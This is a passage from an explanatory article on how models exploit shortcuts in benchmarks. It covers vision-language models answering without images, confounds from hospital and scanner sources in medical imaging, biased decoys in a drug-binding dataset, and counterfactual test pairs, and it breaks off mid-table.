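All nine scores without images are well above chance, so the main finding still holds after the correction. But Asadi and colleagues' stronger claim, that in every case the accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that the images added, does not hold. It would require every mirage score to be above 50%, and by their own counts Gemini 3 Pro's is below 50% on two benchmarks. The model also had the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks in the table, so better guessing from the text can't explain its lead.

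There is no agreed level at which a mirage score becomes a problem. *OpenMedReason* (2026) introduces a medical benchmark and reports that Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 72.0% to 54.9% when blank images replaced the real ones. That gives a mirage score of 76%, in the middle of the range that Asadi and colleagues found alarming. *OpenMedReason* instead presents the fall as evidence that text alone is not enough to solve its questions. The two readings are compatible, because text is enough for many of the questions and the images help with others.

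### A text-only model and a chest X-ray exam

The best-known result in *Mirage* concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters (adjustable values), on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

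*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how its questions were made, which suggests where the cues came from. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned the written radiology reports into questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. A model that writes hundreds of thousands of wrong answers is likely to write them in recognisable ways, as SNLI's crowd workers did. Some findings are also much more common than others.

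The human comparison used three radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best of them scored 77.27%. The text-only model had been trained on far more of the benchmark's questions than any resident could study. Its higher score is strong evidence that the wording predicts the answers in ReXVQA, but weak evidence of how well radiologists read X-rays. It also doesn't show that the vision-language models were using the same cues.

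### Models that were told to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark makers before *Mirage* often told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without comment. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. Within MMMU-Pro, scores with the instruction to guess were lower in 23 subject categories, higher in five and equal in two. A filter that tells models to guess will therefore miss some questions they can answer without the image.

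The researchers infer that models have two ways of working. They suggest that a model answering as if there were an image draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is possible, but the guessing prompt also asked for an answer "based on your knowledge" and for a reason, and either request could have changed the score.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) examines the internal activity of two open models. For each question, it compares a model's answers with and without the image, and uses the comparison to label the answer given with the image as mirage-like or not. A simple classifier could predict these labels from the model's internal activity, but one given only the text could not. *Mirage Probes* argues that mirages are two kinds of failure that earlier work had treated as one. Its labels are only a proxy, because nobody can observe directly whether a model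 used the image it was given.

### Cleaning a benchmark by removing what models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean:

1. Run every model under comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training data, and remove whatever it gets right too.
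4. Score all the models, with images, on the questions that are left.

Applied to GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models without the optional step, B-Clean removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. Much of this removal comes from luck, so the figures don't show that about three quarters of the questions can be answered without their images. A random guesser gets a five-option question wrong with probability 0.8, so three independent guessers all get it wrong with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. B-Clean would therefore remove 49% of five-option questions if all three models guessed at random. With four options it would remove 58%.

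The three models scored above chance, but many of their correct answers were still lucky guesses. Suppose GPT-5.1 could work out a share *k* of the MicroVQA answers from the text and guessed evenly among the five options for the rest. Its score without images would be *k* + 0.2(1 − *k*). Setting this equal to its actual score of 0.438 gives *k* = 0.30, so about 147 of its 456 correct answers would be lucky guesses.

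The overlap between the models' correct answers supports the same conclusion. If the wording of certain questions gave the answer away, all three models should tend to get those questions right. If their successes on MicroVQA were independent, B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions, close to the actual 77%. On MMMU-Pro, it would have removed 85% under independence, but the actual figure was 75%, so the models tended to succeed on the same questions there.

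A stricter rule for removal would reduce the effect of luck. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if a group of models, tested without the images, averages at least two thirds on it. With three random guessers, that rule would remove about 10% of five-option questions instead of 49%.

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, below the 20% expected from guessing. If luck alone had determined which questions were removed, the benchmark would have shrunk but the score would not have changed much. A model that ignores images and always gives its text-only answer would score 0% on the cleaned benchmark, because the cleaning has removed every question for which that answer is right. A model that looks at the image but is partly swayed by its text-only answer will do worse on the remaining questions than on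 a fair sample, because that answer is always wrong on them. GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 remaining questions correctly, where guessing would give 48 on average. Guessing would produce 37 or fewer about one time in 20, so the shortfall could be chance, but it is in the direction expected from this selection of questions.

The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.1's performance came from text. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They also report that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes are small. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM by about ten questions out of 514, and on MMMU-Pro by about five out of 428. On MMMU-Pro, the loss of GPT-5.1's eight-point lead is more notable than the swap.

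Cleaning can also create new cues, as Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model trained on the remaining data can use it to predict those labels. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance the cues across the labels, which is close to what Goyal and colleagues did with pairs of pictures.

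### Why a failed baseline doesn't clear a dataset

B-Clean leaves only the questions that three models could not answer without the image. Their failure doesn't prove that answering these questions requires visual understanding. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed why in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using altered versions of SNLI.

One version has three copies of each example, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels, so its accuracy can't exceed one third. A model that sees both sentences can read the answer from the premise. A premise-only test would expose this trick, so another version has a code word in each sentence. Code word A in the premise and B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. The other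 combinations are arranged so that each code word occurs equally often with every label. A model can't get the label from either sentence alone, but it can get it from the pair of code words without understanding the sentences.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered contradiction, apparently because people in captions that mention cameras are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a human reader. That may be too strict, since "train" is some evidence that a child is playing with toys, but answering from a single noun is not the reasoning that the dataset was meant to test.

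A cue can also lie entirely within the image. If an arrow always pointed to the abnormality in a set of scans, models would fail without the image and pass with it, whether or not they could recognise disease. Removing the whole image can't expose such a cue, which is one reason some researchers test models on X-rays with only the lungs hidden.

### Solvable benchmarks, ignored images and blind models

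When a model scores well without images, people may conclude that the benchmark can be solved without them, that the particular model doesn't use the images it is given, or that it can't interpret images. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues establish that large parts of several benchmarks can be solved without images, but they say they don't claim models never use images. Marcus goes further in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, calling *Mirage* a "damning" paper on the illusion of visual understanding.

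Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a language model that could ignore the premise actually did. They trained a model on SNLI with all its cues, then took examples that a simpler model had got right, in most cases from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise described the girl walking the ox in a green field, and the new one described the ox carrying her through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. The model got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten examples right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. So it used the premise most of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger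 conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but not proof that it does.

Some medical models ignore the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept each yes-or-no question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The swap left the correct answer unchanged in one condition and reversed it in the other. A model that reads X-rays should keep its answer in the first condition and change it in the second.

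| Model | Correct answers changed when the new X-ray had the same answer | Correct answers changed when it had the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often whether or not they should have. The other three models use the X-ray, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray no longer supported them.

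The same study shows that input removal can make a model look more dependent on images than it is. With no X-ray, Gemma declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present. When shown a photograph of a cat, it often replied that there was no chest. The removal test suggests that Gemma relies completely on the image, yet it kept 46% of its correct answers when the X-ray showed the opposite. Lotfinia and colleagues explain that removal measures what a model does without an X-ray, which need not match what it does with one.

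Removing the images can also understate how much a model uses them. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two versions of a model for reading tissue slides. On the PathVQA benchmark, the smaller version scored 94.6% with images and the larger 95.1%. Without images, the smaller fell to 62.1% and the larger only to 86.2%. The larger model may just be better at inferring the answer from the question, and it could still make heavy use of the slide whenever it has one.

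The difference between the two scores also doesn't show how individual answers changed. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing exams for health workers, with and without the images. They sorted the answers into four groups: right both times, right only with the images, right only without them, and wrong both times. If the images corrected 100 answers and spoiled 100 others, the overall score would stay the same even though the model was responding to them. For the commercial models, images added 5.7 points on the exam for physicians and 39.8 points on the one for public health nurses, so a result from one exam may not hold for another. Models built for medicine showed little sign of using the images.

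*Mirage* provides the best evidence against the claim that leading models can't see, which is the hardest claim to defend. Its cleaning left 428 MMMU-Pro questions that none of the three models had answered correctly without the image. With the images, the models answered 67% to 73% of them correctly. Even if some of the earlier failures were bad luck, guessing would give only about 25%, so the images must have supplied most of what the models needed.

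### Training models to decline

Why would a model answer a question about an image it never received? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this to training. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. Training lowers a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The lowest average penalty for a model that uses the image is H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(*A* | *Q*). The difference is

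H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

which is the information that the image adds to the question. If a yes-or-no question leaves the answer completely open, the image can add up to 1 bit. If the wording already makes one answer 95% likely, it can add at most 0.29 bits, so ignoring the image costs the model little. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or wrong images, so nothing in training teaches a model to decline. The argument shows that training tolerates models which ignore images, though not that it usually produces them.

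Ahmed and colleagues then retrained ten open models. As part of the retraining, they showed each question with its real image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. Before this, the models gave mirage answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images. Afterwards the range was 3% to 18%, and most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's scan. But retraining also made the models sometimes decline when the image was fine. One model did so in 3.5% to 25% of cases across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

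If models learn to decline in this way, leaving out the image will reveal less about benchmarks. A model that declines every question without its image has a mirage score of zero, even on a benchmark like ReXVQA, where many answers can be guessed from the wording. To detect cues in the wording, researchers would still need to train a text-only model on the questions, as Gururangan and colleagues did with hypotheses in 2018.

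## How can one tell whether a model learned where the data came from?

Medical images often contain traces of their source, which may be a hospital, a scanner or a public collection. Scanners differ in noise and contrast, and hospitals differ in how staff position patients and mark the images. As in the earlier example of two hospitals, a model can use these traces as a shortcut when sick and healthy cases tend to come from different sources. In the extreme case, all the sick patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another.

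Researchers can check whether a model learned where its data came from by hiding the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis, or by training a model to predict the source. They can also test the model at a site that supplied no training data, or alter the traces of the source in an image and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

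A model could score high just by telling the two training hospitals apart. One that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what they showed, had an AUC of 0.861. In the two collections together, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. For a ranking with only two levels, the AUC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86.

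The network did about as well on Indiana's X-rays, with an AUC of 0.815, as it did within either training hospital, where it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading because many of its comparisons between an ill patient and a well one were also comparisons between hospitals. This makes the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 easy to misread as a failure on Indiana's X-rays.

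Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but almost every part of the image contained information about the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

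To find out whether the pneumonia networks used these traces, the researchers assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only how those cases were divided between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
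| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the pooled test and the worse it did in Indiana. Differences between Indiana's patients and the others can't explain this pattern, because the Indiana test set was the same for all five networks. But that test set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is imprecise.

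The problem can arise even with data from a single hospital. Another network classified portable X-rays at Mount Sinai as coming from a ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

In early 2020, most published Covid detectors were trained on Covid X-rays from one public collection and non-Covid X-rays from elsewhere. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could tell such collections apart with most of the lungs hidden. They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels. They then trained the image-recognition network AlexNet to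 identify which of four collections each picture came from. The AUC for separating the Covid collection from each of the other three was 0.928, 0.987 and 0.993.

By comparison, a Covid detector from Lombardy had an AUC of 0.80. According to Maguolo and Nanni, its developers avoided the problem of mixed collections by gathering their own images. A detector trained on mixed collections could therefore have a higher AUC without using the lungs in the images.

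This control, often called a dataset classifier, gives researchers a baseline for any diagnostic model built from the same collections. If the diagnostic model does no better than the classifier, its score is no evidence that it recognises the disease. A higher score doesn't prove that it recognises the disease either. Maguolo and Nanni point out that their test gives only a minimum for what a model could score by recognising the source, because the hidden centre of the picture also contains traces of that source.

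They also trained AlexNet to recognise Covid using the Covid collection and two of the three others, then tested it using images without Covid from the remaining collection. Under the stricter of their two ways of splitting the data, the AUC was 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on which collection they left out of training. The last figure, which is worse than guessing, came from leaving out a collection of children's X-rays. These looked unlike the other images without Covid, so the network tended to label them as Covid.

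*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether a single cue, such as sharpness or contrast, separates the positive images from the negative ones. The networks detected both cues in COVIDx, an open Covid dataset from computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though other cues could still be present in those three.

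### CT scans with the pancreas removed

In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (2021), Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues built a system to detect pancreatic cancer and trained and tested it on four versions of the same CT scans. The 82 scans without pancreatic tumours came from one public collection, and the 82 with tumours came from another. The AUC was 0.82 with only the pancreas visible, 0.95 with the whole scan, 0.97 with the pancreas removed and 0.98 with images that contained only noise.

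The result with the pancreas removed is ambiguous. The researchers set the organ's pixels to zero, which leaves a hole in the shape of the organ. A tumour can change that shape and often distorts the surrounding tissue, so the system could have learned something about the disease from the hole or the tissue around it. A fixed square like the one Maguolo and Nanni used doesn't show the organ's shape, but it covers much more of the picture.

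The noise images avoid both difficulties. To make them, Mahmood and colleagues subtracted neighbouring slices of a scan, which cancels most of the anatomy, and then averaged small uniform patches of the result. Since these images show nothing recognisable of the body, the most likely explanation for an AUC of 0.98 is that the two collections used different scanners, settings or image processing. Even the AUC of 0.82 for the pancreas alone may be partly due to these differences, because the pixels inside the organ also contain noise.

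All four versions did worse on scans of 116 new patients, ill and healthy, all taken on the same kind of scanner. These scans were also of a different type from the training scans, so losing the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The original test sets had only about 17 scans in each round, so the differences between 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 mean little.

### Testing at an outside hospital

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained Covid detectors in the way that was then common. They took 408 Covid X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and all the X-rays without Covid from NIH. When tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers then trained models on the Spanish X-rays, expecting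 fewer shortcuts because these all came from the same region. Those models also did well on new images from their own dataset and poorly on images from the first dataset.

A difference in the labels could have caused the drop. X-rays in publications are likely to show clear signs of Covid, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid, and the drop remained.

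X-rays carry markers that show which side is left or right, and the style of these markers differed between the collections. The researchers also swapped the markers between a Covid image and a negative one. This raised the model's odds of Covid about a million-fold for the negative image and lowered them about 280-fold for the Covid image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect on the Covid image, and only four did on the negative one. This is strong evidence that the markers affected the model's output, but a single pair of images can't show how often the markers determined the diagnosis.

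Testing a model on images from a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, still did well on images from new hospitals. If more men than women had Covid at both the original and the new hospital, a model could score well at both by recognising sex. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of Covid. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the models' remaining performance at new hospitals depended on such cues.

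A lower score at an outside hospital doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut either, because the patients and labels change along with the hospital. In the pneumonia study, the Indiana X-rays all came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to go to the radiology department. Scores can fall even when the hospital stays the same. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Covid model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set ran almost a year further into the pandemic.

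### Drug molecules without the protein

In drug discovery, a similar shortcut can come from how researchers chose the molecules. *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* (Chen, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) examines a dataset for models that predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein. For each of 102 proteins, DUD-E contains molecules that bind in experiments, called actives, and others that presumably don't, called decoys. The makers of DUD-E looked for decoys with the same physical properties as the actives, but discarded the 75% of candidates most similar in structure to the actives. This reduced the risk of including a decoy that binds, but it also let models separate the two groups without using any information about the protein.

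Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network for each protein on three-dimensional models of the molecules in its binding site. The average AUC was 0.98. It stayed at 0.98 when they trained new networks with a single dummy atom in place of the protein, and when they trained networks with the protein but removed it for the test.

The protein's structure was the same in every example given to these networks, so using it could do little to improve their predictions. Chen and colleagues then trained a network on ten proteins and tested it on the other 92, a task that should require taking the differences between proteins into account. The average AUC was 0.80 with or without the protein.

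They then changed the source of the decoys, using molecules known to bind to other proteins. The table gives the average AUCs for networks trained on the molecules alone.

| Protein in the test | Original decoys | Replacement decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The same as in training | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Different, with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Different, with another function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

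In the bottom row, performance fell to chance, so the networks' small success with the original decoys probably came from the way DUD-E's makers chose those decoys. The AUC in the top row stayed high because molecules that bind to the same protein tend to resemble one another. A chemist looking for variants of a known drug can use that resemblance, but it helps little with a protein for which no binding molecules are known.

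Later work tried to improve the decoys or the testing. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* introduced a model that designs decoys with properties closer to those of the actives. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*, a review, repeats the advice to train comparison models on the molecule alone and on the protein alone. It also reports the view that DUD-E can still be used to test models trained on other data. Chen and colleagues had tested two such models, which had average AUCs of 0.709 and 0.632, compared with 0.725 for AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that fits molecules into proteins.

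### Recognising a scanner and relying on it

If a model can predict the source from an image, a diagnostic model could in principle use the same information, but it may not. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested both whether a model could predict the source and whether a diagnostic model used that information. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of laser light into the body and records the sound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The study found that four scanners of the same model each left distinctive noise and distortions in their images.

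The tests on people used images from two of the scanners, covering 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Even after the researchers had corrected the known differences between the scanners, a network could identify an image's scanner with an AUC of 1.0. With only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, recorded at several wavelengths, the AUC was still 0.98.

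They then trained networks to detect the disease. Each training set contained 96 people, half of them ill and half scanned on each device. In one set, 75% of the people scanned on one device were ill, compared with 25% on the other. With equal groups like these, the strength of the link between device and disease, called φ, is the difference between the two shares, here 0.5. In another set, half of the people on each device were ill, so φ was zero. The table shows the AUCs that Bender and colleagues report for the disease models.

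| Link between scanner and disease in the test data | Trained with the link | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the first training set | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| None | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Reversed, equally strong | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Reversed, complete | 0.34 | 0.78 |

The model trained with the link between scanner and disease relied heavily on the scanner. The one trained without it did about equally well on every test set, although its early layers still contained plenty of information about the scanner. The scanner was therefore easy to recognise in both cases, but it distorted the diagnosis only when it had predicted the disease in training. The two scanners were different versions of the same scanner model, so these results may overstate how much identical machines differ.

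The same distinction applies to foundation models, large networks that researchers train on broad collections of data and reuse for many tasks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cites a test of 20 such models on tissue slides from 34 medical centres. Several of them grouped images more by centre than by biology. In another experiment it describes, filtering hospital information out of one model's features lowered the AUC for predicting the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the disease score therefore didn't depend on the removed information.

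A source classifier also needs its own negative control. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that the site of a brain scan can be predicted from the output of a network not yet trained on brain scans, so a high score may reflect image differences that almost any network's output would preserve. Sites also differ in the people they recruit, so a classifier may be detecting differences between patients as well as between scanners. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) therefore separately measures how well a model's features predict the scanner and how well its diagnoses transfer to another scanner.

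Balancing the training data can remove the shortcut. It produced a model that treated both photoacoustic scanners alike, whereas correcting the images left the scanners fully recognisable. But balancing usually means discarding data, which can make a small dataset too small, and it is impossible when all the sick patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another. DeGrave and colleagues note that training a model to ignore the source won't work in that case either, because the source and the diagnosis are the same information. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that adding images doesn't necessarily help, since the new images may contain the same link.

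### When the source is a useful cue

However, the source of an image can be real medical information. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The review of foundation models also notes that hospital and scanner can be associated with disease severity and with how doctors refer patients. Doctors consider such things, so it may seem odd to forbid a model from using them.

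The photoacoustic results give a rough idea of the possible gains and losses. The model trained with the link scored 0.06 higher than the balanced model when the link persisted and 0.09 lower when there was no link. The test sets were small enough that the gain could be chance, but a model that uses the source clearly depends on the link persisting.

The reply therefore holds only if the link exists where the model will be used and is likely to last. In the Covid and pancreas studies, the link came from which collections the researchers chose, and it would not appear in any clinic. Pneumonia rates differed between Mount Sinai and NIH partly because Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Even a real link may disappear when a hospital replaces its scanners.

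The cue must also differ among the patients the model has to tell apart. Knowing the hospital can help a model estimate how likely pneumonia is overall, but it can't help rank patients within that hospital. Recognizing a ward scanner could help the model separate ward patients from emergency patients. But staff already know where the patient is, and they may count the same evidence twice if they combine that knowledge with the model's output. Developers could avoid this by training the image model on balanced data and entering the patient's location separately, where doctors can see its effect.

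Some cues help a model predict a diagnosis at every hospital but have little medical value. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. In the NIH collection, many of the X-rays labelled pneumothorax already show the tube. A model that detected tubes could score well wherever doctors use them, but in an emergency department it might miss patients who had not yet been treated.

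## Does the answer change when the decisive detail changes?

To test whether a model recognises collapsed lungs by their chest tubes, a researcher can erase the tube from an X-ray and run the model again. The lung is still collapsed, so the diagnosis should stay the same. The two X-rays are a counterfactual pair because they differ only in the tube.

In this example the edit should not change the answer. If it does, the model was relying on something irrelevant. Other edits should change the answer. If the researcher kept the tube but replaced the collapsed lung with a healthy one, a model that repeated its diagnosis would have missed the evidence. A good test includes both kinds of edit, because a model that gives the same answer to every input passes whenever the answer should stay the same. Lotfinia and colleagues used both when they swapped X-rays between patients.

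Researchers also have to know which detail to edit. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of X-rays with and without a watermark, but points out that nobody can anticipate every artefact in a real dataset.

### Why both answers must be right

Suppose a test contains 100 pictures of four-legged dogs and 100 copies in which an editor has added a fifth leg. The model must say whether each dog has four legs or five.

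| Model | Originals right | Edited copies right | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "four" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Counts the legs in half of the pairs, otherwise answers "four" | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Always counts the legs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both pictures right. The model that ignores the legs has the same average accuracy as a coin toss but a lower pair accuracy, because it never gives different answers to the two pictures in a pair.

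Many studies report only the two separate scores, *a* for the originals and *b* for the edited copies. Those scores still limit pair accuracy to between *a* + *b* − 1 and the lower of the two.

### Negated arguments, swapped nouns and rewritten reviews

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao used pairs to explain a suspiciously good result from BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. The task was to read a claim and a reason, then pick which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people with no training in the task.

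Words such as "not" appeared more often in the right assumption than in the wrong one. Niven and Kao therefore added a copy of every argument with the claim negated and the right and wrong assumptions swapped. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right assumption becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. A model that uses only the assumptions picks the same one both times, so it gets one of the two right. When Niven and Kao retrained BERT on this kind of data, its accuracy averaged 50% and was 53% at best. Unfamiliar questions can't explain the failure, because BERT had been trained on similar ones. But the original training set had only about 1,200 arguments, so the result is better evidence of how BERT reached its earlier 77% than of what it could have learned with more data.

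In the same year, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published a test called HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models for natural language inference answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't entail it. This rule gives the right answer for half of the sentence pairs in HANS and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT scored 84% on an ordinary test. On HANS, it was nearly perfect when the rule worked, but got at most about 16% right in each of the three groups of examples where the rule failed.

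For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy and two colleagues then trained BERT 100 times with different random starting points. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their scores on sentences that swapped subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The ordinary score therefore gave almost no indication of which copies had learned that word order matters. Larger models later did better on HANS, and Tu and colleagues (2020) traced such gains to a small number of ordinary training examples where the word-overlap rule fails.

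Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had crowd workers make positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, with as few changes as possible. They called the result *counterfactually augmented data*. A simple linear classifier trained on the original reviews classified 80% of unseen original reviews correctly, but only 51% of the rewritten ones. When trained on rewritten reviews instead, it got 91% of rewritten reviews right and 58% of originals. This is partly because the rewriting left incidental words in place. If critics tend to dislike horror films, "horror" predicts a bad review among the originals and a good one among the rewritten versions. BERT relied less on such words, and its accuracy fell only from 87% on the originals to 82% on the rewritten reviews.

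Gardner and colleagues (2020) turned such edits into a routine way of testing. They asked experts to make small changes to test examples from ten datasets, and called each group of related examples a *contrast set*. In one of the datasets, a model has to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. The model they tested scored 76% on the original examples and 61% on the edited ones, but it got every example right in only 30% of the sets.

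CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), adds edits that should not matter. For example, swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline should not change whether a system classifies the tweet as positive or negative. Across the five systems tested, three of them commercial, the swap changed the classification of between 6% and 21% of tweets. Researchers later changed names and numbers in mathematics questions for the same reason.

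### Five-legged animals and four-striped shoes

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five leading models of the time on pictures of familiar things with one detail altered. For example, they added a leg to birds and mammals, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and added or removed rows on game boards. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question correctly on unaltered pictures. On the animals with an extra leg, they were right 2% of the time, and about 94% of their answers were the usual number. People who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted correctly 94% of the time.

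Across seven kinds of picture, the models averaged 17%. One of the seven was optical illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal. In the altered versions, the circles really were unequal. For the illusions, Vo and colleagues averaged the scores on original and altered pictures, so the result is close to the 50% in the table of dogs. The last column below gives the limits on pair accuracy, calculated from the two separate scores.

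| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Average | Possible pair accuracy |
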